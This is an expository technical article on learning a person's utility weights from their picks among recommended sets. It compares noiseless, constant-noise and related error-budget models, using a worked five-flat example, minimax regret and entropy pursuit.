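# Learning a person's utility function from their choices among recommended sets: noiseless, constant-noise and logit response models

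## How a choice from a recommended set becomes evidence about what a person values

Preference elicitation is the study of how to find out what a person values, so that an adviser or a computer program can recommend something to them or decide on their behalf. For example, a website might show a student three flats from its list, with the rent, size and distance from the university for each. The student clicks on one, which may end the search but is also evidence about what they value. If they choose a bigger flat across town over a cheap one beside the campus, the choice reveals something about how they weigh space against rent, and the website can use this to pick the next three flats.

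The recommended set is the group of options shown together. It serves as advice, because the student may take one of the flats, and also as a question, because their choice is evidence about what they value.

The older way to learn a person's values was to ask for numbers. In the standard gamble, an interviewer offers a choice between some outcome for certain and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, then varies the probability of the best outcome until the person's answer changes. The probability at that point is the utility of the certain outcome, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes the usual medical version, in which the interviewer asks whether the person would take a pill that cures them with probability p and otherwise kills them painlessly. The interviewer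 has to repeat this for every outcome, and the paper's own problem, choosing a prenatal test, had more than 70. People need training before they can answer such questions, and many still contradict themselves.

Picking a favourite from a short list is much easier than giving each option a number. This is why comparisons of two options are the most common kind of question in the field, according to *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025). But a pick shows only which option a person prefers, not by how much, and it may be wrong, since people misread, hurry and change their minds. Estimating values from picks therefore takes some theory.

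### Options, weights and expected utility

Each option x is a list of attribute values x[1], x[2] and so on. A utility function u(x; w) gives a number for how much the person values x, and it depends on a list of weights w that differs from person to person. The standard choice is a linear function:

u(x; w) = w₁·x[1] + w₂·x[2] + … + wₙ·x[n]

For a car, the attributes might be fuel economy and engine size, and the weights determine how much engine size the person would give up for another mile per gallon. The system is given the attributes of every option and the form of the function, but not the weights w.

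Linear utility functions are popular in large part because they are convenient. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* notes that software for large combinatorial problems often handles only linear functions, though it also cites psychological research in support of linear models. The attributes can be transformed first, which makes the restriction less severe. For example, a sum of weighted logarithms is nonlinear in the attributes but still linear in the weights. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) supplies most of the definitions used here. Its main theorems do not require linearity, but they do require the form of the function to be chosen in advance. If a person cares about a balcony only when the flat is quiet, and the function has no term for that combination, the model cannot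 learn this preference from any number of choices.

The system represents its uncertainty about w as a belief, a probability distribution P(w) over the possible weights. Before the first pick, this distribution is the prior. Chajewska and colleagues proposed estimating it from other people's utility functions, which medical centres collect in databases for cost-benefit studies. More recently, *Agentic-Priors* (2026) proposed having a large language model supply the starting estimates from what is known about the user, such as age or car ownership. If nothing is known, a uniform prior is enough.

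Given a belief, the expected utility of an option is its average utility over all the weights the person might have:

EU(x) = ∫ u(x; w) P(w) dw

If the system may recommend only one option, it should recommend the one with the highest expected utility. This option also minimises expected regret, the average shortfall in utility from the option that would have been best for the person. With linear utility, EU(x) is the utility of x at the average weights, so the system can choose a single recommendation as if those weights were the true ones. To interpret a pick, however, it must use its full belief about the weights, not only their average.

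### Bayes' rule for a pick

Suppose the system shows a set of k options and the person picks one. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

P(w | pick) = P(pick | w, set) × P(w) / ∫ P(pick | w′, set) P(w′) dw′

The denominator is the overall probability of the pick, averaged over the old belief. It is the same for every w and only makes the new probabilities add up to one, so the rule is easier to remember as

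P(w | pick) ∝ P(pick | w, set) × P(w)

The system already has the prior, P(w). The other factor, P(pick | w, set), is the response model, which gives the probability that a person with weights w picks this option when they see this set. The set, the prior and the pick do not determine the response model, so someone has to assume it or estimate it from data before the system can update.

A small example shows how much hangs on this factor. Viappiani and Boutilier imagine a seller of laptops with two kinds of customer: video editors, who care only about processor speed, and travelling executives, who care only about battery life. A customer looks at a fast laptop and a long-lasting one and picks the long-lasting one. For any two candidate weights a and b, Bayes' rule says that

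P(a | pick) / P(b | pick) = [P(pick | a, set) / P(pick | b, set)] × [P(a) / P(b)]

The pick therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "executive" by the ratio of how often executives make that pick to how often editors do. This factor depends on how often people choose the wrong laptop, so the same click can be strong or weak evidence. If editors never make that pick, the factor is infinite and one click is enough for the seller to be certain. If both groups pick the wrong laptop one time in ten, the factor is nine. If everybody clicks at random, the factor is one and the seller learns nothing.

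A system that learns from choices therefore uses a response model even if its designers never specify one. For example, a program that rules out every w under which another option in the set beats the chosen one is using the noiseless model, which assumes that people never choose a worse option by mistake.

With more picks, the new belief after one becomes the old belief for the next. After T picks,

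P(w | all picks) ∝ P(w) × P(pick 1 | w, set 1) × … × P(pick T | w, set T)

Using this product also assumes that w is the same for every choice and that, given w, a mistake in one choice does not change the probability of a mistake in the next.

### How a computer holds a belief

The integrals above rarely have a closed-form solution. With most common priors, the belief after a choice no longer belongs to the prior's family of distributions. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, kept the update exact by representing the belief as a mixture of truncated bell curves. But each answer doubles the number of curves, so one becomes 1,024 after ten answers, and the program must eventually fit a simpler mixture.

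The common remedy is to represent the belief with many samples of the weights w, called particles. The program draws them from the prior and gives them equal importance. After each pick, it multiplies each particle's importance by P(pick | w, set), then rescales the importances to sum to one. Expected utility is then the average over the particles, weighted by importance.

Viappiani and Boutilier used 50,000 particles in their simulations. After several picks, nearly all the weight tends to settle on a handful of particles, so the program used slice sampling to draw new ones from the current belief every four to eight picks. Reweighting took less than a second, but redrawing took 30 to 60 seconds, which is a long wait for someone using a website. Particles are still in use. *GUIDE* (2026) represents its belief with them and updates it from pairwise choices and from free-text statements by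 the person.

In such a program, the response model is one line of code, the multiplication. A researcher can therefore easily replace it, run the same picks through several models, and compare the resulting beliefs.

### Five items and one unknown weight

Viappiani and Boutilier supply an example small enough to work by hand. There are five items with two attributes each, and a single unknown weight w between 0 and 1:

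u(x; w) = w·x[1] + (1 − w)·x[2]

The prior is uniform, so every value of w is equally likely at the start. For the student, the first attribute can be the size of a flat and the second its closeness to campus, both scored from 0 to 1. A student with w near 1 cares almost entirely about size.

| Item | x[1] | x[2] | Expected utility | Best of the five when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.515 | between 0.167 and 0.466 |
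| x2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.550 | between 0.466 and 0.667 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | below 0.167 |
| x4 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | above 0.667 |
| x5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.400 | never |

The average weight is 0.5, so each expected utility is the mean of the two attributes. The best single recommendation is x2. It is the student's true favourite over only a fifth of the range of w, a smaller share than x4 or x1, but it does fairly well over most of the rest.

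Now let the recommended set be the pair x1 and x4, a smallish flat fairly close to the campus and the largest flat on the list, which is also the most remote. Their utilities are two straight lines:

u(x1; w) = 0.35w + 0.68(1 − w) = 0.68 − 0.33w

u(x4; w) = w

The lines cross where 1.33w = 0.68, at w ≈ 0.511. The student is better off with x4 if w is above that value and with x1 if it is below. Under the uniform prior, the system therefore gives x1 a 51% chance of being the preferred flat and x4 a 49% chance.

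The utility gap between the two flats, u(x4; w) − u(x1; w) = 1.33w − 0.68, runs from −0.68 for a student who cares only about closeness to 0.65 for one who cares only about size. At w = 0.5 it is −0.015, so a student with that value would be almost indifferent between the two. A click on x4 makes larger values of w more likely. The response model determines how much more likely they become, and whether a value such as 0.5 remains possible.

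### From single questions to recommended sets

The Bayesian treatment of the problem took shape around 2000. Chajewska and colleagues treated a patient's utilities as random quantities, and their program selected each question to maximize the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the final decision. They noted that people's answers are least reliable near the point of indifference, but their update still treated every answer as true and gave zero probability to any utilities that contradicted it.

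Two years later Boutilier used Bayes' rule with an explicit response model, which had one fixed probability of a wrong "yes" and another of a wrong "no". He kept these rates fixed to simplify the presentation, and offered no evidence that people err at a constant rate. The paper was mainly about planning whole sequences of questions. Some questions are useful only because of the follow-up they make possible, and a program that looks only one step ahead will never ask them.

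Both of these papers dealt with yes-or-no questions about gambles. Price and Messinger (2005) turned to recommended sets. They chose all the items in a set together to maximise the expected value of the person's pick, and assumed that the person picks without error. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, introduced several response models, analysing picks from sets of any size under error-free choice and two kinds of noise. They published a four-page summary, *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, in 2011, and the long 2020 article gave full proofs, worked examples and simulations.

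A related approach uses no probabilities. It keeps the set of weights that are still possible and recommends the option with the smallest worst-case regret. A single mistaken answer can permanently remove the true w from that set. Viappiani and Boutilier, who develop this approach alongside the Bayesian one, name its inability to deal naturally with noisy answers as its main limitation.

Researchers are still changing the response model. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot learns what a person wants it to do by showing two possible movements and asking which is better. The response model has a separate setting for each feature of the movement. When a feature's setting is zero, the update proceeds as though the person had not looked at that feature.

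### Is there a stable utility function to learn?

All of this assumes that the person has a w. Viappiani and Boutilier assume a "true" utility function that governs every answer and every acceptance of a recommendation, and in Boutilier's earlier model the function does not change between questions. The assumption is still common. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025), which asks people to choose between levels of privacy and accuracy, calls a hidden utility function the "typical modeling assumption". *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) also assumes that the true function is unique and that the answers contain no errors.

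A serious objection from behavioural economists is that people often construct their preferences while they are choosing. A student who has never rented before may have no rate of exchange between space and distance until they compare two flats, and the rate they then form may depend on which two flats they saw. The medical interviews that Chajewska and colleagues review are consistent with this. Different methods of questioning produce very different utilities for the same person, and the order in which the interviewer runs through the odds also changes the result. Random slips could explain some of the order effect. If the interviewer lowers the odds step by step and stops at the first change of answer, a slip will sometimes make them stop too early. It is harder to see how slips alone could explain wide disagreement between methods.

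Viappiani and Boutilier concede most of the point. They call the utility function a "methodological convenience" and agree that helping people discover and construct their preferences is an important job for a recommender. But they reply that a system still has to uncover those preferences, however they arose. They also try to demand less of the person by asking for comparisons instead of numbers and allowing for errors in the answers.

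The reply is sound if the student finishes constructing their preferences early. A student who settles on a rate of exchange by the second or third set then behaves like someone who had it all along, so the first few picks do limited harm. The reply is much weaker if the sets keep changing the student's preferences. The product of response probabilities would then combine evidence about several different w's as though they were one. It would also give the same belief whatever the order of the sets, even though the student's preferences would depend on that order. A response model with some noise can treat a little drift as error, but none of the standard models represents drift explicitly.

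### Three response models

If the person has a stable w, or something close to it, we still need a model of how w determines their picks. In the noiseless model, the person always picks the option with the highest utility in the set. In the constant-noise model, they sometimes make mistakes, at a rate that stays the same however good or bad the alternatives are. In the logit model, mistakes are common when options have nearly equal utility and rare when one option is much better than the rest.

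The three response models lead to different beliefs after the same click on x4. They may still recommend the same sets to begin with, and mathematics can largely settle whether they do. Only evidence from real choices can show whether people err less as the utility gap widens, or whether a third flat in the set changes the odds between the first two. Anyone building such a system also needs to know how much harm assuming the wrong model does, and whether they can avoid it by estimating the noise from the same choices that reveal the weights. Viappiani and Boutilier listed estimating the noise this way as future work in 2011 and again in 2020. The final test of any of these models is how well the utilities it yields predict a person's future choices.

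## The noiseless model: people pick the best option shown

The noiseless model assumes that a person always picks the option with the highest utility in the set. The probability that a person with weights w picks x from a set S is

P(x | w, S) = 1 if u(x; w) > u(y; w) for every other option y in S

P(x | w, S) = 0 if u(x; w) < u(y; w) for some other option y in S

A pick from k options therefore gives k − 1 inequalities, one for each option the person turned down. Bayes' rule sets the belief to zero wherever w violates any of them and rescales the rest so that it adds up to one. The weights that satisfy every inequality so far make up the feasible region.

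With linear utility, each inequality makes a straight cut through the space of possible weights, so the feasible region is a solid with flat faces, and each pick trims it further. A program that represents the belief with particles deletes those on the wrong side of the cut. Ten picks that each eliminate half the particles would leave about 49 of 50,000, so the program has to keep drawing new ones.

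The formula does not cover ties. Viappiani and Boutilier allow any consistent rule for breaking them, including a random one. The rule rarely matters, because exact ties have probability zero if the belief is spread smoothly over w. It does matter if the belief covers only a few candidate weights and one of them makes two options equal. If the person then chooses between them by a coin toss, the update multiplies that candidate's probability by a half, whichever option they pick.

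### A click on the largest flat

In the five-flat example, the student sees x1 (smallish and fairly close to campus) and x4 (the largest and most remote) and picks x4. This choice implies that the weight w is at least 0.511, where the two flats are equally good. The prior was uniform from 0 to 1, so the new belief is uniform from 0.511 to 1, and the average of w rises from 0.5 to 0.756. The expected utility of x4 rises from 0.5 to 0.756 and that of x2 from 0.55 to 0.729, so the best single recommendation changes from x2 to x4.

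We can also infer from the click how the student ranks flats they have not seen. Anyone with w above 0.466 prefers x2 to x1, and every w in the feasible region is above 0.466. The same kind of check shows that x2 and x4 are both better than x3 and x5 throughout the region. One click has reduced four possible favourites to two, and showing x2 and x4 as a second set is enough to decide between them. If the student picks x4 again, w is above 0.667 and x4 is the best of the five. If they pick x2, w is between 0.511 and 0.667 and x2 is the best.

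### What a pick leaves open

The click does not change the relative probabilities of values inside the feasible region. For example, w = 0.52 and w = 1 were equally likely before the click and still are, even though a student with w = 0.52 prefers x4 by a utility gap of only about 0.01, while a student with w = 1 prefers it by 0.65. Showing the same pair again would not help the website tell these students apart, because the model predicts with certainty that both would choose x4 again.

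A different pair does help, because its utility lines cross at a different value of w. If the system can always find a pair whose lines cross in the middle of the remaining range, each pick halves that range, and ten picks narrow w to less than a thousandth of the original range. A series of picks, each showing only which option the student prefers, can therefore reveal how much closeness the student would give up for space.

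The available flats limit how precisely a student's choices can reveal w. The utilities of the five flats cross at ten different values of w, one for each pair, so even error-free choices can only place w in one of eleven intervals. The widest runs from 0.717 to 1. A longer list of flats would have more crossings and allow a finer estimate.

No list of picks can reveal the scale of the utilities, because doubling all of them changes no pick. The example fixes the scale by making the two weights add up to one. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, fix it by giving every person's weight vector the same length. They also study a richer kind of answer, in which people report whether their preference is strong, meaning that the utility gap exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 0.3 and the student strongly preferred x4 to x1, w would have to be at least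 0.737 instead of 0.511.

### The case for assuming perfect choices

The noiseless model has no noise parameter to set. The other two models require setting an error rate (constant noise) or a sharpness (logit) before the person's first choice, often without any data on how that person chooses.

The noiseless model also learns fast, because each pick permanently rules out some weights instead of making them a little less likely. When Viappiani and Boutilier simulated error-free users choosing between pairs of rental flats from a list of 187, their Bayesian program found the best flat after roughly 10 to 15 picks.

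The conclusions are also easy to explain. The website can tell the student that it dropped x1 because they preferred x4, and that anyone with that preference also prefers x2 to x1. The student can check this reasoning and object to it. Dropping a flat because of a small change in a probability distribution is harder to explain.

Theorists also use the model because it gives a best case. If perfect answers to some kind of question cannot reveal something, worse answers to the same questions should not reveal it either. Ge and colleagues assume perfect answers to find the limits of learning from a large population when each person answers only one or two questions. They also assume that the options are varied enough to test any trade-off between attributes. They prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the population's average weights, and therefore the option with the highest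 average utility. But it does not reveal how widely people's weights vary around that average.

Their proof uses a population split into two exactly opposed halves. Suppose that half the students choosing flats in one city want nightlife nearby, half want to avoid it, and none of them cares about anything else. In a second city, the students are split in the same way over whether the building allows pets. If two flats differ in both respects, the students in either city divide evenly between them, so one answer per student is not enough to tell which issue divides the city. A second answer from each student is enough, because a student in the first city who picks the livelier flat once will do so again, whatever the rule on pets. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights.

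The best-case argument is sound if noise only corrupts the correct answer. This is true of the constant-noise model, whose error rate is the same whatever the utility gap. In the logit model, the error rate depends on the gap, so errors are evidence of how strong the preference is. Suppose the website could show x1 and x4 to the same student a hundred times. A student who never errs would give the same answer every time, and w could still be anywhere on that side of 0.511. If the student followed the logit model with a known sharpness, the proportion of picks for x4 would give a good estimate of w. Viappiani and Boutilier likewise observe that for some sets a noisy answer can be more informative than a perfect one. However, they also prove that the most informative set under perfect answers is worth at least as much as the most informative set under logit noise.

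### Minimax regret: the version without probabilities

The feasible region does not depend on the prior, except for any weights that the prior rules out at the start. A system can therefore drop the probabilities and work with the region alone. It then needs another way to choose a recommendation, since it can no longer compute an average. The usual choice is minimax regret. The regret of an option x for a person with weights w is the utility they lose by taking x instead of their favourite:

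R(x; w) = max over y of u(y; w) − u(x; w)

The maximum regret of x is the largest value of R(x; w) for any w in the feasible region. The system recommends the option whose maximum regret is smallest. For the five flats, the values before and after the click on x4 are:

| Item | Maximum regret before any pick | Maximum regret after the pick of x4 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| x2 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
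| x3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x4 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| x5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Before the first pick, minimax regret recommends x5, which is not any student's favourite for any w, but is mediocre for everyone and so never disastrous. Expected utility would have recommended x2. After the pick, both methods recommend x4, and minimax regret also guarantees that the student loses at most 0.05 by taking it.

This guarantee is the main reason to use the method when the stakes are high and there are no data for building a prior. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, worked on such a case with the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which must allocate housing to far more people than there are homes. Its officials can say which of two allocation policies they prefer, but find it very hard to set out their full preferences. Simple prior knowledge is also easy to include.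 For example, knowing that a car buyer cares more about fuel economy than luggage space adds one more inequality.

Viappiani and Boutilier tested the method on the 187 rental flats, which came from a real university database and had ten features each, such as price, size and distance to the university. They simulated 50 users who had randomly drawn weights and answered without error. To build each set, the program started with the minimax-regret recommendation, then repeatedly added the flat that would cause the greatest regret if the user had to choose from the set so far. The maximum regret of the recommended flat reached zero after about 35 questions on average with sets of three, and after about 20 with sets of five. Its true regret, calculated from the users' actual weights, which the program didn't have, reached zero after about 25 and 10 questions, so the program was recommending the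 right flat about ten questions before it could prove it.

Few real people would answer 35 such questions. Vayanos and colleagues say preference surveys usually ask around ten, to avoid tiring people. So a real student would often stop while the guarantee was still loose, even if the recommendation was already good. The simulated users also never made a mistake, so the experiment measures how fast the method learns when its assumption is true but doesn't test the assumption itself.

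### One slip is enough

The main objection to the noiseless model is that it cannot recover when a person makes a mistake. Suppose the student has w = 0.2 and so cares mostly about being close to campus. Their favourite is x1, with a utility of 0.614. They mean to click on x1 but hit x4, and the program removes every w below 0.511, including the true one. No later pick can bring it back, because each update multiplies its probability, which is now zero.

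The next set is x2 and x4. This time the student pays attention and correctly picks x2, which leaves the range from 0.511 to 0.667. Since x2 is the best flat for every value in that range, the program recommends it with a maximum regret of zero. But the range also depends on the student's first click, which was a mistake, so the student actually gets a utility of 0.34, which is 0.274 less than the best flat would give.

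Showing x1 and x2 would reveal the error, because the student would pick x1, which no w in the range allows. But efficient questioning tends to hide mistakes because it skips pairs like this one, where the model already predicts the answer. Viappiani and Boutilier note that one common strategy, which compares the current recommendation with the option that causes its maximum regret, can never empty the feasible region. This keeps the program from breaking down, but it also means a slip produces no warning.

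Contradictory picks from the same set are also a problem. If the student picks x4 from the first pair on Monday and x1 from the same pair on Tuesday, w must be at least 0.511 and at most 0.511. A single point has probability zero under a smooth belief, so the Bayesian program has no w left and must divide by zero. A minimax-regret program that allows ties would keep the point. It would set w to exactly 0.511, with no uncertainty, and recommend x2 with a maximum regret of zero, even though the student's picks contradict each other.

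Even if slips are rare, a long session will probably rule out the true w. If a person has an independent 5% chance of slipping on each pick, the probability that the true w has not been ruled out is 36% after 20 picks and 17% after 35. People do contradict themselves, and Viappiani and Boutilier call the noiseless model unrealistic in general.

### Budgets for error

Several methods keep the inequalities but loosen them. An early one is UTA, which Viappiani and Boutilier describe in their review of related work. It adds a slack term to each inequality, the amount by which w may violate it, and finds the utility function that minimizes total slack. UTA can always produce an answer, even from contradictory picks, but it usually returns one best-fitting function and doesn't show how many others fit almost as well.

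Vayanos and colleagues keep a whole region and give the person an error budget. If the person picks x over y in question t, the requirement becomes

u(x; w) − u(y; w) ≥ −εₜ, with every εₜ ≥ 0 and ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ B

A weight vector w stays in the region if the errors needed to explain all the picks add up to no more than the budget B. With B = 0, this is the noiseless model. With B = 0.1, the click on x4 keeps every w above 0.436, rather than only those above 0.511. If the student then contradicts this by picking x1 from the same pair, the region runs from 0.436 to 0.586. This is sensible, since a person who goes back and forth between two flats probably finds them about equally good.

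The analyst still has to choose B. If B is too small, contradictory answers can still empty the region, and if it is too large, the answers rule out very little. Vayanos and colleagues suggest a rule for when random shocks to utility are normally distributed: B grows with the size of the shocks and with the square root of the number of questions. This rule assumes that positive and negative shocks cancel out, but errors can only use up the budget, so it may set B too low for a long survey. Adding B also gives up one of the model's main advantages, which is that it has no noise parameter.

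Another approach, which Vayanos and colleagues attribute to Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013), caps the number of wrong answers instead of their total size. Vayanos and colleagues consider their own budget more realistic because it permits mistakes only between options of similar utility. That is an advantage if people err mainly when they are close to indifferent. But a budget of 0.1 does not allow for the student with w = 0.2 who hit the wrong button, because that slip requires an error of 0.414. A cap of one wrong answer would allow the slip whatever its size, but then the first pick alone would rule out nothing, because it might be the wrong one.

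Both repairs also treat every w in the region the same, whether it explains all the picks without error or only by using the entire budget.

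## The constant-noise model: people slip at a fixed rate

In the constant-noise model, a person still has a favourite in every set but sometimes picks something else by mistake. They pick each of the other options with the same small probability β, however good or bad it is, and the favourite with the probability that remains:

P(x | w, S) = α = 1 − (k − 1)β if x has the highest utility in S

P(x | w, S) = β for every other option in S

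With two flats and β = 0.1, the student clicks on the better flat nine times in ten. Viappiani and Boutilier require β to be less than 1/k, which makes α greater than β. At β = 1/k the person would pick every option equally often, so their picks would reveal nothing about their utility function. If q options tie for best, the person picks each of them with probability (1 − (k − q)β)/q.

Economists often describe the same behaviour as a tremble. With probability 1 − τ the person picks the best option, and with probability τ they tremble and pick at random from the whole set, including the best option. Each worse option then has probability τ/k, so

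β = τ/k and α = 1 − τ + τ/k, or equivalently τ = kβ

A 10% error rate on pairs is therefore a 20% tremble rate, because half of the trembles land on the better flat anyway.

The two versions are interchangeable when every set has the same size. If the size varies, the designer has to choose whether to hold β or τ fixed. With β fixed at 0.1, a student who sees five flats picks a wrong one 40% of the time, and one who sees ten picks at random. With τ fixed at 0.2, the error rates are only 16% and 18%. A fixed τ seems the better default for mis-clicks, since there is no obvious reason for them to be four times as common when a page shows five flats instead of two.

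When a person trembles very often, their choices are hard to interpret as a favourite plus mistakes. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, propose an index of how closely a person's random choices resemble maximising a preference. The index falls as trembles become more common, but past a threshold it rises again, because the person looks more and more like someone indifferent between all the options.

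### A click worth nine to one

Suppose again that the student sees x1 and x4 and picks x4, with β = 0.1 and a uniform prior. Before the click, 48.9% of the belief lies above w = 0.511, where x4 is the better flat. Bayes' rule multiplies that share by 0.9 and the other 51.1% by 0.1, which gives 0.440 and 0.051. After rescaling, 89.6% of the belief lies above 0.511 and 10.4% below it.

The average of w rises from 0.5 to 0.704, compared with 0.756 under the noiseless model. The best single recommendation is still x4, but it leads x2 in expected utility by 0.011 instead of 0.027.

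The click multiplied the odds between the two regions by α/β = 9. This factor is the same for every pair of flats, whether the student is almost indifferent between them or finds one of them terrible. Because the factor is finite, no number of picks can rule out a weight that had some probability at the start. If the student picks x4 and later picks x1 from the same pair, the second pick divides the odds by nine and restores the original belief.

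The general formula is simple when all the sets have the same size. Let e(w) be the number of picks that would have to be mistakes if the person's weights were w. After T picks,

P(w | all picks) ∝ P(w) × β^e(w) × α^(T − e(w))

With β = 0.1 and pairs of flats, a weight w becomes nine times less likely with each extra choice that would be a mistake if w were correct. The method attributed to Bertsimas and O'Hair, which caps the number of wrong answers, also counts mistakes, but it keeps or discards each w outright. The constant-noise model instead keeps every w and lowers its probability with each mistake.

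For example, suppose the student first picks x4 over x1 and then picks x2 over x4:

| Range of w | Mistakes needed | Belief before the picks | Belief after both picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.511 | 1 | 51% | 23% |
| 0.511 to 0.667 | 0 | 16% | 62% |
| 0.667 to 1 | 1 | 33% | 15% |

The noiseless model would put all of the belief in the middle range. The constant-noise model has the same boundaries and only makes the system less certain which side of each one the student is on.

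It also reveals no more about the strength of a preference, even if the system repeats the question. Suppose one student sees x1 and x4 a hundred times and picks x4 on 60 of them, while another sees the pair 20 times and always picks x4. The first student seems nearly indifferent, but x4 leads by 20 picks in both cases, so the model gives the same belief about w, with odds of 9²⁰ to 1 that the student prefers x4. A 60–40 split is very improbable at a 10% error rate, but it is equally improbable for every w on the same side of 0.511, so the split can't favour values close to that boundary.

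### The case for a fixed error rate

The constant-noise model works well for mistakes that have nothing to do with what the options are worth. For example, a page shifts while it loads and the student taps the wrong flat, or they are talking to a friend and click on whatever is nearest. These slips are as likely when one flat is far better as when the two are almost equal.

The constant-noise model also limits the damage any one answer can do. If earlier picks favour one region by 81 to 1, a single contrary click reduces the odds to 9 to 1, and the system keeps the same recommendation or asks again. A designer sets this limit by choosing β. At a 3% error rate, one pick between two options changes the odds by a factor of about 32.

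The third advantage is mathematical: the error rate does not depend on w, so the noise behaves like a communication channel whose error rates are known in advance. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, used this to work out how fast a system can learn from picks and which questions achieve that speed.

### Picks as messages through a noisy channel

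Pallone and colleagues distinguish the true response, the option that the person's weights favour, from the signal, the option the person picks. The weights and the set determine the true response. Given the true response, each signal has a fixed probability, regardless of the weights or the set. In information theory, a rule that randomly alters messages in this way is a noise channel.

Entropy measures uncertainty about the weights w, and is higher when the belief is more spread out. Halving the range of a uniform belief lowers its entropy by one bit. Since w affects the pick only through the true favourite, the pick provides exactly as much information about w as about the true favourite. The expected fall in entropy therefore depends only on the channel and on the probability, under the current belief, that each option is the true favourite.

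The largest possible expected fall is the channel's capacity. For constant noise, it is

C = log₂ k + α log₂ α + (k − 1)β log₂ β

The system reaches this maximum when it assigns each option in the set the same probability of being the person's favourite. If it already assigns one option a high probability, it learns less from the answer.

For pairs with β = 0.1, the capacity is 0.53 bits, compared with one bit for an error-free pick. Ten ideal questions lower the entropy by ten bits if the person never errs, but about 19 are needed if the error rate is 10%. The information lost is greater than the 20% tremble rate because, as Pallone and colleagues point out, the system does not know which picks were trembles. If it did, the loss would be only 20%, since four picks in five are deliberate.

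The capacity formula also shows how much depends on which version of the model a designer holds fixed:

| Options shown | Error rate if β = 0.1 | Most bits per pick | Error rate if τ = 0.2 | Most bits per pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.53 | 10% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.66 | 13% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.55 | 16% | 1.37 |
| 9 | 80% | 0.05 | 18% | 1.96 |

With β fixed at 0.1, sets of three are best and sets of nine are nearly useless. If the tremble rate τ is fixed instead, adding options always helps. Pallone and colleagues fix τ but warn against using this result to choose the size of a set, because people faced with too many options may stop giving useful answers.

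### Entropy pursuit

Entropy pursuit is the strategy of always asking the question with the largest expected fall in entropy. It takes only the next question into account, which can be a serious weakness in other problems. Pallone and colleagues prove that here it is optimal over any number of questions, provided the system can always construct a set whose options are equally likely to be the favourite. This is because the capacity, C, is the same at every step. No strategy can lower the expected entropy by more than C per question, and entropy pursuit lowers it by C every time, for a total of T × C after T questions.

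This is consistent with Boutilier's warning about looking only one step ahead. Boutilier valued a question by how much it improved the final decision, whereas entropy can fall before the decision changes.

The system can always construct such a set if it can invent options with any attributes, but a website with a fixed list of flats has to use the closest set it can find. Small departures from an equal split matter little, because the loss grows with the square of the departure.

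In the five-flat example, entropy pursuit starts with x1 and x4, which split the belief 51 to 49. If the student then picks x4 over x1 and x2 over x4, as in the table of ranges above, the most informative pair is again x1 and x4. It now splits the belief 23 to 77 and is expected to yield about 0.39 bits. A program using the noiseless model would never repeat this question, but repeating it is useful under constant noise because the earlier click may have been a slip.

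The strategy can also produce sets that are poor recommendations. After the first click on x4 alone, the pair with the most equal split is x1 and x5, at 48 to 52. The student's choice between them would be informative, but the student has just turned down x1, and x5 is nobody's favourite. This can happen because entropy pursuit selects sets to learn about w, including details that don't matter for choosing a flat.

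Pallone and colleagues tested entropy pursuit with simulated readers choosing among 13,108 physics papers. They measured how often the program wrongly predicted which of two randomly chosen papers a reader would prefer. Entropy pursuit did about as well as a strategy that directly minimised this error but needed far more computation. When the noise was high, though, the program learned nothing about the readers' preferences from choices among three papers, and pairs were more reliable. The simulated readers erred at a fixed rate that the program knew, so the tests support the strategy but provide no evidence about how people err.

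### Where the model has been useful

In the 2002 experiments, Boutilier set the probability of a wrong answer at 3%. The framework also allows a different rate for each type of question, so a designer can give harder types a higher error rate without making the rate depend on w.

Gajos and Weld (2005), in *Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization*, tested a program called Arnauld with simulated users who gave the opposite of their intended answer at a fixed rate of 5% or 10%. Arnauld learned how people like software controls to look by asking questions such as whether they would rather set the lights with a slider or a drop-down list. With the better of two methods for choosing questions, it produced nearly optimal designs after about 25 answers, even at the 10% rate. The other method did noticeably worse with errors than without them because it was slow to ask again about the preferences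 that a wrong answer had affected.

Arnauld looked for weights that satisfied the answers by as wide a margin as possible, with slack for contradictions. It did not use the constant-noise model to learn, so the experiment shows that a learner can cope with constant noise without assuming it.

The economists Harless and Camerer (1994) used a fixed error rate in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* to compare theories of how people choose between gambles. Earlier tests usually counted the answers that fitted a theory and ignored any pattern in the rest. If people slip at a fixed rate, the other answers are informative too, because a set of answers that a theory can explain with one slip is more likely under that theory than a set that requires three. Harless and Camerer estimated the theories by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the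 observed answers most probable, and applied the method to 23 data sets. They compared theories across many people rather than learning one person's weights, but they counted slips in the same way.

### Near-ties and terrible options

Someone choosing between two almost equal flats surely makes more mistakes than someone choosing between a good flat and a terrible one, but the constant-noise model gives both the same error rate. With β = 0.1, it predicts that a student who cares only about size will pick the smaller flat, x1, one time in ten, although it is worse for them by 0.65. The predicted probability of picking x4 also jumps from 10% to 90% as w passes 0.511, even though students just on either side of that value have almost identical preferences.

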